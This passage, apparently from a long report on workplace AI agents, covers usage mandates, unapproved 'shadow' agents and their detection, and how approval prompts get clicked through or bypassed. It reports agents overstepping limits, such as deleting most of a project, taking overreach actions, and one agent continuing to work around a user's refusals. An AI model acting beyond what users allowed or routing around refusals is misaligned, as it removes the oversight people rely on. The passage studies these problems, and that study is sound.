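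The memo gives engineers an alternative to padding their usage. Engineers who find that AI tools don't help with their work are asked to write down why and tell their manager, and the company will treat this as a finding rather than a fault in the engineer. In Alter's terms, engineers then have less to lose by objecting openly, so a quiet workaround becomes less attractive. Whether this works depends on how managers treat the first few people who try it.

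### The Stanford study of mandates

The Amazon and MedTech cases show people padding their numbers but include little about how the requirement felt to them. The *Washington Post* covered this in a November 2026 article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). It reported that some employers require workers to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University told the newspaper that "you can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value". According to research he co-authored, mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but employees later tend to feel devalued and disengaged, and find ways to meet the requirement without thinking.

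*Want Employees to Embrace AI?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes the research Karunakaran carried out with Roshni Raveendhran of the University of Virginia and Tami Kim of Dartmouth College. They interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm, all of which had adopted generative AI tools. Employees in administrative, creative and technical jobs whose companies required them to use AI felt that their work had lost its meaning. One was reluctant to learn new skills because they might be out of date within a month.

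The team also spent nearly two years at the law firm observing two divisions that were almost identical in size, practice area, pay and promotion structure. Both had the same licence for a tool the researchers call LawBot, which helps draft contracts and non-disclosure agreements. In one division, the manager presented it to paralegals as a way to draft documents faster. They used it for their existing tasks and reported feeling like cogs in a machine. In the other, the manager asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. Those paralegals used LawBot for legal research and case analysis, and asked to attend strategy meetings with the attorneys. They used the tool 58 per cent more than their colleagues in the first division and experimented with it 70 per cent more.

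The manager's words may not explain the whole difference, because the second division also had formal training, weekly lunches for sharing tips, sessions with the vendor, mentoring and weekly time to explore the tool. With only two divisions and no random assignment, the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed. It also doesn't isolate the effect of compulsion, because it compares two ways of introducing an available tool. The evidence on mandates comes mostly from the interviews, in which people may blame a requirement for worries about their jobs that they would have had anyway.

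Other divisions copied the approach, and Karunakaran told Canadian HR Reporter's *Want staff to embrace AI at work?* (2026) that the new message worked at first. But those divisions still judged paralegals mainly by how many cases they got through, and use of the tool declined. The paralegals apparently gave more weight to how the firm evaluated them than to what it told them about AI.

### The case for requiring use

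The case for requiring AI use is stronger than the stories of padding suggest. After a month of free access at MedTech, about one employee in seven had tried a tool that could save a salesperson half an hour or more on a single task. People put off learning new software for reasons such as being busy or having a routine that works well enough, and they may never find out whether it would have helped them unless they are required to use it. Gong and colleagues accept that the mandate overcame this inertia, and they advise adjusting such targets as evidence comes in.

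Usage figures can also help a company that treats them as a reason to ask questions. Amazon's memo advises managers to ask why teams in the lowest tenth for AI adoption are not using it effectively, and to check whether heavy use in the top tenth goes with matching gains in what those teams deliver. The second check might also uncover tokenmaxxing, since padding raises use without those gains.

Amazon's claim that usage correlates with results is harder to assess. The memo attributes the correlation partly to teams that embraced AI and delivered more, but strong teams may just adopt new tools sooner. The correlation could also weaken once people know their careers may depend on their usage count, because those with weak results have the most reason to inflate it.

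Employers can also argue for required use on oversight grounds, since a company can vet and log one agent more easily than a dozen tools that employees chose themselves. This argument supports requiring employees who use an agent to use the approved one, but not requiring them to use a minimum number of tokens.

### What targets do to oversight

The best-documented effect is that usage figures no longer reflect real work. There is direct evidence of this in MedTech's query logs and less detailed evidence in Amazon's leaderboard. Inflated usage wastes computing and also distorts the records companies use to decide which teams need training, which tools to keep and where agents do enough to need closer supervision. A team that pads its figures may attract scrutiny it doesn't need, while another team with fewer runs but access to live payments gets none.

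Needless runs should also give reviewers more to check, though this is an inference. Unlike a pointless question to a chatbot, a pointless task given to an agent produces actions, and each action may require a prompt, a review or at least a log entry. The agents at Amazon used computing capacity, but Tilo does not report that they burdened reviewers or broke anything. They could have done so, since an agent generally has the same access whether or not its task is useful.

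Padding can also distort measures of oversight, such as the rejection rates that IMDA would use to spot rubber-stamping. Suppose a developer's agent proposes 200 actions in a month and she rejects ten of them, a rate of 5 per cent. To raise her token count, she then gives it needless tasks that add 300 harmless actions, all of which she approves. Her rate drops to 2 per cent, although she has reviewed her real work as carefully as before. A colleague who never reads approval prompts could make his rate look acceptable by rejecting a few actions on a task he had invented.

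Pressure for speed and volume may shorten the checks that people make. The Stanford research offers some direct support for this. According to Canadian HR Reporter, it found that workers trying to hit targets such as token counts can fail to cross-check their work and leave errors in briefs for others to deal with. That account is second-hand, gives no figures and concerns legal documents. Nobody has yet shown that usage targets make developers read an agent's approval prompts less carefully. Tangermann mentions reports, which Amazon disputed, that AI tools had caused downtime at the company, but does not link the downtime to targets.

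On the last working days of the month, MedTech employees sent more than twice as many queries a day as they had in the first half. If a monthly quota had the same effect on agent use, a reviewer with the same hours each day would have less than half the usual time to check each action. The share of runs that served no purpose would also be highest on those days, and a careless approval would be easiest to excuse.

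## Agents the company has not approved

Engineers at Amazon argued openly for a coding agent that their company had not adopted. Elsewhere, employees often use the tool they want on a personal account without arguing for it first, and the approved product's prompts and logs don't cover that use. Companies had the same problem with private databases and file-sharing sites, known as shadow IT, long before agents existed, and research on those earlier cases helps explain why people do it.

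### What shadow IT research found

In 2019 Stefan Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 studies of shadow IT, which they characterised as covert, meaning that people set it up without involving the IT department. They concluded that chief information officers (CIOs), who run a company's IT, vastly underestimate how much of it there is. Canale and Soulis, who cite the review, say it usually arises because business units need tools sooner than the IT department can provide them, and because cloud services, consumer apps and personal devices make it easy to get them without asking. Few of the people involved mean any harm. A sales team facing a four-month wait for a customer database can rent one online in an afternoon, and the only trace may be a small monthly charge on somebody's card.

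People may hide such a tool only from IT. Werner's *Shadow AI at Work* reports a Cybernews survey in which 59 per cent of US employees said they used AI tools their employer had not approved, often with a manager's support. A whole department can know about a tool that the CIO has never heard of, which probably explains part of the underestimate.

People give much the same reasons for using unapproved AI as they gave for older workarounds. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 80 per cent of the workers who used unapproved AI said it was easier to use their own accounts, and 78 per cent said their team already used the tool and considered it normal. The approval process was too slow or difficult for 57 per cent, and 49 per cent said the approved tools did not meet their needs. Only 6 per cent said they had not known they needed approval. That is hard to reconcile with Canale and Soulis's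 description of a typical user who often doesn't know that a policy exists. But 57 per cent of all the workers Okta surveyed described their company's AI policy as unclear, hard to find or non-existent, so many may know that they should ask without knowing what the rules allow.

IT has to find a shadow system before the company can decide what to do with it, and shutting it down is only one option. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 such systems in which companies phased some out, replaced others, and kept the rest under the management of IT or the business unit.

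### From chatbots to agents

Unapproved AI use at work began mostly with chatbots. Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a chatbot. Such uploads leak company information, though the company can often see visits to the chatbot in its web traffic.

A shadow agent also takes actions, using the access rights of whoever runs it. If the developer with the billing bug installs one on her work laptop, it can use services she is still logged in to and install more software without consulting IT first.

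An unapproved agent may also leave software behind. If an employee asks it to check for double charges every night, it can write a script and schedule it. If she uninstalls the agent a week later, the script will keep running. IT never approved the script either, so the script is also shadow IT. If the script calls a language model to decide which customers to refund, and then refunds them, it is another shadow agent.

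Agents also leave behind downloaded packages and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, small programs that connect an agent to tools and data through a common standard. According to Canale and Soulis, the security company Snyk examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8 per cent of the developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of these servers were missing from their company's central inventory.

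Unapproved AI sometimes enters a company without anyone installing it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) describes AI features added to software a company already uses. The product may have passed its security assessment before it had the feature that would have concerned the assessors.

### A model of how shadow agents multiply

Canale and Soulis argue that these leftovers could make shadow IT grow much faster than it used to, and they put the argument into a simple model. It begins with the older kind of shadow IT. Let Sₜ be the number of unapproved tools in a company in month t, and Aₜ the number of employees who adopt them. Then

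Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + κAₜ

Each month, every adopter brings in κ (kappa) new tools, and a share δ (delta) of the existing tools disappears because IT removes them or people abandon them. Once all N employees are adopters, the total settles at κN/δ, where tools are added as fast as they disappear.

With agents, the equation becomes

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

X is the number of unapproved things that agents make, such as scripts, automations and connections, which Canale and Soulis call artifacts. A is now the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of them adds ρ (rho) artifacts a month. Canale and Soulis assume that ρ is much larger than κ, because asking an agent for a tool takes almost no effort. A share φ (phi) of the artifacts are agents themselves, and each of those makes σ (sigma) more artifacts a month with no person involved. The total still levels off, at ρN/(δ − σφ),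 if σφ is smaller than δ, but it grows exponentially if σφ is larger, however few employees the company has.

Suppose a company has 100 people, all of them adopters. The values here are invented, like those Canale and Soulis use in their own illustration. In the older pattern, each person picks up a new tool every 20 months (κ = 0.05) and 5 per cent of the tools disappear each month (δ = 0.05), so the company ends up with 100 tools. Now suppose each person has an agent make something every two months (ρ = 0.5). A fifth of these artifacts are agents (φ = 0.2), and each of those makes another artifact every two months (σ = 0.5). σφ is therefore 0.1, twice δ. Starting from zero, the company has about 800 artifacts after one year, 2,200 after two and 4,800 after three. If it gets better at finding them, so that 15 per cent disappear each month, the total levels off at 1,000.

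The total would also level off at 1,000 if only 5 per cent of artifacts disappeared each month but none ever made another. In this example, easier tool-making alone produces ten times as much shadow IT as before, but the total grows without limit only if artifacts make other artifacts.

Canale and Soulis present the model as an argument rather than a measurement. They do not know the real values, know of no measurement of σ, and do not claim that any company has passed the threshold. Exponential growth follows from the form of the equation, which leaves out limits such as computing budgets, employees' attention and the number of tasks worth automating.

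The model gives a script that somebody ran once and forgot the same weight as a nightly job that touches customer accounts, so a large total may not matter much if most artifacts are throwaway. The model may also underestimate the total, because it assumes that a constant share of artifacts disappears each month. A security team of two can only remove so many, and the share it removes would shrink as the total grew. The model is most useful as a guide to what a company should count, starting with how many of its automations call a language model and how many of those a person set up.

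### How many employees use unapproved AI

In the largest study, from 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,000 people around the world for a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Canale and Soulis report that 58 per cent of employees regularly used AI tools for work, and that they used free public tools more often than tools from their employer. About 44 per cent admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61 per cent avoided revealing when they had used it.

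Neither figure counts the people who use unapproved tools. Employees can break policy by pasting customer data into an approved chatbot, and people hide AI use that breaks no rule. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 17 per cent of employees hid their AI use without admitting to breaking policy.

One reason workers hide their AI use is fear of what others will think. In PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), 33 per cent of those who used AI for their job said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers or leaders. Nearly as many cited restrictive policies or judgement from coworkers. The worry about coworkers may be justified. Atlassian reported that honesty about AI use at work was backfiring, after an experiment in which people rated a colleague's competence, effort and laziness.

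Companies with a commercial interest in the results paid for most of the 2026 surveys. PagerDuty sells software for handling IT incidents, and Okta sells login and access controls. Lenovo sells computers and IT services, and its survey features in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* and HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Resume Now, whose results appear in HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, helps people write CVs and has less to gain from the findings.

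| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty, April 2026 | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in four countries | Ever used AI tools at work while believing that company policy did not allow it | 66% of those who had used AI for work |
| Okta, March 2026 | 492 knowledge workers in seven countries, all of them recent AI users | Ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security | 52%, including 24% who did so regularly |
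| Lenovo, in HRD, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 workers | Use AI outside the IT department's oversight | Between one-fifth and one-third |
| Resume Now, in HRD, May 2026 | 1,020 employees | Used "personally sourced" AI tools for work | 76% |

Resume Now's high figure is the easiest to explain, because an employee can use a personally sourced tool at a company that provides no AI tools and does not object to employees using their own. In the same survey, 52 per cent said their employer provided either no AI tools or only free public ones.

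Lenovo's figure is low partly because it covers employees in general, while PagerDuty's and Okta's percentages exclude people who do not use AI at work. Balakrishnan (2026) reports a slightly higher figure than Lenovo's, more than a third, from a Thomson Reuters survey of professional workers.

The results also depend on the period covered. Any "ever used" figure includes people who tried an unapproved chatbot once, years ago. Okta's share falls by more than half when it counts only regular use. In Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, 71 per cent of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, but 51 per cent did so every week.

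PagerDuty's figure is higher than Okta's, even though its question is stricter and counts only people who believed they were breaking the rules. Part of the gap comes from the countries surveyed. Okta included France and Germany, which PagerDuty did not, and only 31 and 32 per cent of respondents there had used unapproved tools, compared with 67 per cent in the United States. Reweighting Okta's national figures to match PagerDuty's mix of countries raises Okta's total to about 59 per cent. Company size may explain some of the rest, since PagerDuty found 72 per cent at companies with 1,500 or more employees and 60 per cent at smaller ones.

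Another PagerDuty result is a reason to treat all these numbers with caution. Of the people who had broken the rules, 48 per cent said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. If so, employers had taken formal action against nearly a third of all the AI users in the survey, which seems implausible, especially for a practice that people supposedly hide. Some respondents may have counted a general reminder about policy as a warning.

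A cautious estimate is that about half of people who use AI at work have used a tool their company had not approved, and perhaps a quarter do so regularly. Executives may not expect this. In Okta's survey, 90 per cent of 292 executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into the AI tools in use. Okta presents this confidence as a blind spot, which fits what Klotz and colleagues found about CIOs. But Okta did not match executives with workers from the same companies, so some of the confident executives may have been right.

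### How many use unapproved agents

Most of these surveys concern AI tools in general, and people who answer yes may be thinking only of chatbots. The most prominent figure for agents comes from Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, which states that 29 per cent of employees have used unsanctioned AI agents for work tasks. A footnote in Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) gives the source as a survey of 1,725 data security professionals in July and August 2025. The figure therefore presumably reflects what security staff believed about their colleagues. They might have missed a lot of this use, as CIOs did with older shadow IT, or overestimated it. In Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), 38 per cent of the security decision-makers surveyed were concerned about employees using agents without proper approval or human oversight.

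Asking employees directly is also difficult because many don't know what an agent is. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 workers, 52 per cent had a limited understanding of the term. Okta reports that 68 per cent of the workers it surveyed used AI agents, but it gave Microsoft Copilot as an example in its questions, and someone who uses Copilot only to summarise emails is using it as a chatbot.

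Unapproved AI use seems to have consisted overwhelmingly of chatbots at the 27 Australian communications, energy and water companies where Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 people between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one of the companies reported unapproved use, and one interviewee put it at "close to 80 or 90% of people". Some of the users were administrators with elevated permissions. But the interviewees mainly described people typing into public chatbots and reading the answers, and the researchers found no evidence of agents. Most of the interviewees were executives and senior managers, however, who might well not know what an engineer was running on a laptop.

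Software developers are probably further along in using agents, given how many of the machines in Snyk's data had MCP servers, but the data do not show what share of the developers were using agents without approval. A reliable figure would require counting agents on the machines themselves, and Canale and Soulis propose a field study to do this.

### Detecting agents on laptops

Unapproved agents are hard to count because they can look like ordinary software. A company's network equipment may show an encrypted connection to an AI provider without showing which program opened it. A software inventory lists installed products, so it can miss an employee's own script, which has no installer.

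Looking for suspicious behaviour also fails to solve the problem, because many tools that developers use all day keep a connection open to a remote service and run commands, just as an agent does. Canale and Soulis imagine a "behavioural twin" for any agent, the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A detector that considers only the pattern of programs and connections receives identical evidence from both, so it must either flag the harmless twin or miss the agent.

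Agent Detector uses both behaviour and identity to find unapproved AI agents. It scans a Windows computer for programs connected to known AI services and checks whether those programs also run commands. It also uses evidence from settings, installed software and usage history. It does not read prompts or documents. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice but does not block anything.

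Canale and Soulis tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads, and repeated each test 5 times. Most of the synthetic agents sent harmless commands to the computer and contacted real AI services with an invalid key, so they received no answers. The AI components were programs that fell short of being agents, such as one that calls a model but has no tools. The benign workloads included 3 behavioural twins and everyday jobs such as downloading a software package.

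A simple detector that recognised the program names of known products found none of the 12 agents, since none was a known product. Two rules based on behaviour found 9 and 10 of them, but each also flagged 4 of the 9 benign workloads, including all three twins. Agent Detector found all 12 agents in at least three of the five runs, flagged no benign workload, and reported all three components. In five more runs with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents in most runs.

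These scores overstate how well the detector would work in normal use. Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier versions fail on the same tests, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. Normally the scan runs once an hour and can miss agents that are not active at the time, and no scanner on a laptop can detect everything an employee runs. The absence of false alarms on nine benign workloads is also weak evidence. Even if those workloads had been a random sample of office software, the result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in three. Still, the experiment shows that a company can find some agents that its software inventory would miss, and that simple rules about behaviour are a poor way to look for them.

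### Which controls still reach a shadow agent

A company that detects an agent learns whose account it runs under, but not what it has done. The developer could fix the billing bug with an unapproved agent that nobody detects.

When a developer uses an unapproved agent, the company has already failed to control which tools are used. A registry of trusted agents might still keep unknown agents out of systems that check it, but an agent that uses the developer's login appears in those systems as the developer.

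Access limits work best against unapproved agents, because any limit on a developer's account also applies to an agent acting through it. If the developer cannot reach the live payment system, neither can the agent. But the company can no longer give the agent less access than the developer has, so a developer with broad rights in effect gives the agent all of them.

Whether the agent requests approval now depends on the product and on her. A commercial coding agent may well prompt her before it runs the refund script. But she chooses the settings, and the company can't enforce the defaults or see how she responds to the prompts. An agent she wrote herself will prompt her only if she programmed it to do so.

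Human review still covers work that passes through the usual channels. A colleague will review an employee's change to the billing code, though perhaps without knowing that an agent wrote it. Refunds that the agent issues directly from the employee's laptop produce no code change to review.

The payment system's log will still record each refund under her name. Any record of the agent's steps is on her laptop or with a provider that has no contract with the company. An investigator could tell that her account refunded 300 customers at ten past three, but not whether she had read the script or was at her desk.

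## Approval prompts that are clicked through or switched off

When a company persuades its developers to use the approved agent, its approval prompts apply again, but developers may not read them. The fullest evidence on this comes from Claude Code, because its maker, Anthropic, can see how users answer the prompts and has tested whether people notice a dangerous request.

### What a prompt asks for

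Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer with the billing bug sees the command the agent proposes and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask about such commands again.

To answer well, she has to judge what the command will do and whether it belongs to the job she gave the agent. Deleting a folder of old test results may be harmless but have nothing to do with double charges. The refund script is plainly part of the job, but it could pay out the wrong amounts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with phone permissions, which concern access to a protected resource. A coding agent's commands arise as it works, so she can't decide once and reuse the answer.

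Approval prompts usually display the text of a command, which can be a poor guide to its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to run a Python file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code in the file. In another of the paper's examples, a user asked Codex to change one word in one file. The prompt displayed a dense one-line script, with an option to stop asking about the command that edits files in place. Choosing that option could have let the agent later edit quite different files without asking.

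People weaken approval prompts in three main ways. They approve them out of habit, save an allow rule so broad that hardly anything still triggers a prompt, or turn on bypass mode, a product setting that lets the agent act without approval prompts. Using an allow rule or bypass mode is not a workaround if company policy permits it.

### Approving out of habit

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt or warning that a person sees repeatedly. It differs from tiredness, since an alert person can still stop taking in a message she has seen forty times that morning. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research which found that phone users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them, and that repeated exposure to security warnings reduced attention. The presentation of a warning also affected how people responded, so designers have some influence over the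 problem, though each unnecessary prompt slightly reinforces the habit of approving.

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. The rise could reflect less careful users, better-behaved models or a change in who uses the product.

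A high approval rate alone does not show whether reviewers read the prompts. If 97 of every 100 proposed actions are fine, a reviewer who reads every word will also approve 97 of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it suspects that many users click by reflex, partly because users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval and only 3 per cent of its permission requests.

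The comparison shows that users are willing to say no. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different approach, so many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with danger. A careful user would not necessarily reject anything like 39 per cent of commands.

### Rules and settings that remove the prompt

The 97 per cent figure also leaves out every action that produced no prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. Five per cent of these rules allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent covered interpreters, programs such as Python that run other programs. An agent that can run Python without asking can run any Python program, including one it has just written to delete a folder or send a file to a stranger.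 Anthropic regards interpreter rules as essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

Its wording doesn't make clear whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users or only of those with an allow rule. Nearly half of users had in effect turned off prompts for shell commands if the first reading is right, and about a quarter if the second is. Many of them probably just wanted the agent to stop asking for approval each time it ran the tests.

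People may not realise how much access such a rule grants. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7 per cent of respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. Any of them who had saved a blanket rule for Python might already have granted that access, if their own accounts could open the data.

Turning on bypass mode, which switches off approval prompts, is more obviously a choice than clicking through them. One way to turn it on in Claude Code is a command-line option called "dangerously-skip-permissions". According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62 per cent of users have either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

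Some of those sessions were doubtless sensible, because an agent working on a copy of the code in a sealed-off environment can do little damage. The 25 per cent figure does not separate such sessions from those with access to live systems. It is also a share of sessions, so a developer who starts twenty a day counts twenty times as much as one who starts a single session. Anthropic's totals also combine hobbyists with engineers at large companies. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8 per cent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, which suggests employees may be somewhat more cautious than the totals imply.

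Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, about agents that damaged, lost or leaked files, or could have done so. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt had given too little information; six reports involved both. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

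These reports cannot show how risky bypass mode is, because people seldom post publicly about a session in which nothing happened. The similarity between 28 per cent (80 of 290 reports) and the 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode does not show that the mode makes no difference, because the reports cover 13 products and a longer period, and include weaknesses that never hurt anybody. Zhong and colleagues found faults in the model's behaviour in 168 reports and faults in the program around it in 218, so many users had little chance of preventing the harm, however carefully they read.

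### One dangerous command

An approval rate cannot show whether people would notice a bad command, so Anthropic tested this in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

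The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports how many commands only the testers caught and how many only the classifier caught, and the rest of the table is derived from those figures.

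| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both human review and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 per cent), six more than with the classifier alone (89.0 per cent).

At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, people should have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they stopped only six. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too, and those are the ones for which a second check would have been most useful.

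People also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17 per cent early on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Habituation is the natural explanation for the drop, but Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to make the swap. Unless the timing was random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

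The 17 per cent figure is in some ways more worrying, because about five out of six testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. Habituation during the session can hardly explain that. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or had no reason to care.

The testers had little reason to care, since a command that wipes a disk poses little threat on somebody else's test machine, and a paid tester may see finishing the session as the job. A developer working on her own employer's payment system has more to lose and would probably stop more such commands. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, while real ones can be subtler.

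Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the experiment in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans, and it promotes the mode as a way to leave its agent working for hours. It did not publish the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious they were or how closely they resembled the cases its classifier was built to catch. It also did not report false alarms from the experiment, which matter because a check that blocked every action would have scored 100 per cent.

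Results in Anthropic's earlier article partly address that objection. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, a small but more realistic sample. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care.

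The August article also includes evidence from real work. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the share was 2.4 per cent. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Because all the sessions had been flagged, neither figure measures the risk of an ordinary session.

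None of these weaknesses seems large enough to reverse the main result. Real developers would have to be more than six times as likely as the testers to stop these commands to match the classifier. The exact figure of 13.6 per cent is much less certain, and it may not apply to a given company's staff.

### What developers report about themselves

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, 13 of them at companies with more than 500 people. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. Some gave more than one answer, presumably because they treat different requests differently.

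Most respondents checked more carefully when a request looked risky. About three-quarters did so when the agent requested permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. The hospital physicians who gave a real reason only for unusual access did much the same. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it works only if a dangerous request looks unusual at a glance, and the request to run setup.py does not.

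A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. For a third interviewee, a deadline influenced oversight more than the permission settings did. With three hours to deliver something, this person said, "I'm not going to read anything", and would test the result and ship it if it worked.

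In the same survey, 70.1 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with testers who missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands, although both can be true. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and people with strong views about agent permissions were probably more likely to respond. People also tend to overrate their own diligence. And even a developer who studies a long command carefully can fail to see what it will delete.

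Refusing a prompt doesn't always prevent what the user wanted to avoid, either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Agents commonly look for another route when a user blocks one, which is often what the user wants. But a user who wants the agent to leave a database alone may have refused only one of many commands that can reach it.

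Salerno and colleagues warn product designers against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some systems predict a user's choices from her past ones. If she approved the last fifty requests to get through a busy afternoon, such a system could make approving similar requests a permanent rule.

### Deciding in advance

If people answer prompts badly during a task, it might help to have them set rules before the task starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions involving email, travel, purchases and personal data. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were what Yan calls overreach, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass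 or reading private messages.

Participants worked under one of three arrangements. Some approved or refused every action. Others saw only the ten actions a model had flagged as needing a person's decision, which included all seven cases of overreach. The rest first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information.

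The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for those who decided on every action and 54 per cent for those whom the model assisted. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32). Their gap with the model-assisted group was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

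Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. They set 16 to "never" and only 10 to "allow". When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreach actions, compared with 40 per cent among the people who decided on every action and 46 per cent in the model-assisted group. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this arrangement, participants had approved 133 by hand.

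Approval differed partly because participants who had ruled out opening private information never saw those prompts, which left more permissive participants to answer them. This cannot explain the lower total, because the total also counts automatic refusals. Yan could not identify the reason. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already dealt with the danger, but that is a guess. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so their confidence did not indicate how much they had blocked.

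The rule writers also saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, so reducing the number of prompts doesn't automatically make people more careful with the rest.

The experiment simulated a single day in about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. Participants may have welcomed some of what Yan counts as overreach, since nearly all of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, but the gap was slightly larger in the original random sample. The four categories were also broad, and someone who could have written "allow purchases under $15" might have chosen "ask" less often.

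Even so, participants who decided on every action blocked 60 per cent of the overreach, over four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the differences may help explain the gap. Yan's participants only had to supervise. They read plain-language descriptions that included the amount or the recipient, and seven of their 18 prompts called for a refusal. A developer at work is trying to finish something else, reads raw commands and may go a week without seeing one she should refuse.

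### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how asking a person more often could make an agent less safe. The model gives a reviewer's reliability, r, as the probability that she stops a dangerous action when a prompt puts it in front of her. It depends on ℓ, the number of requests she has already reviewed:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

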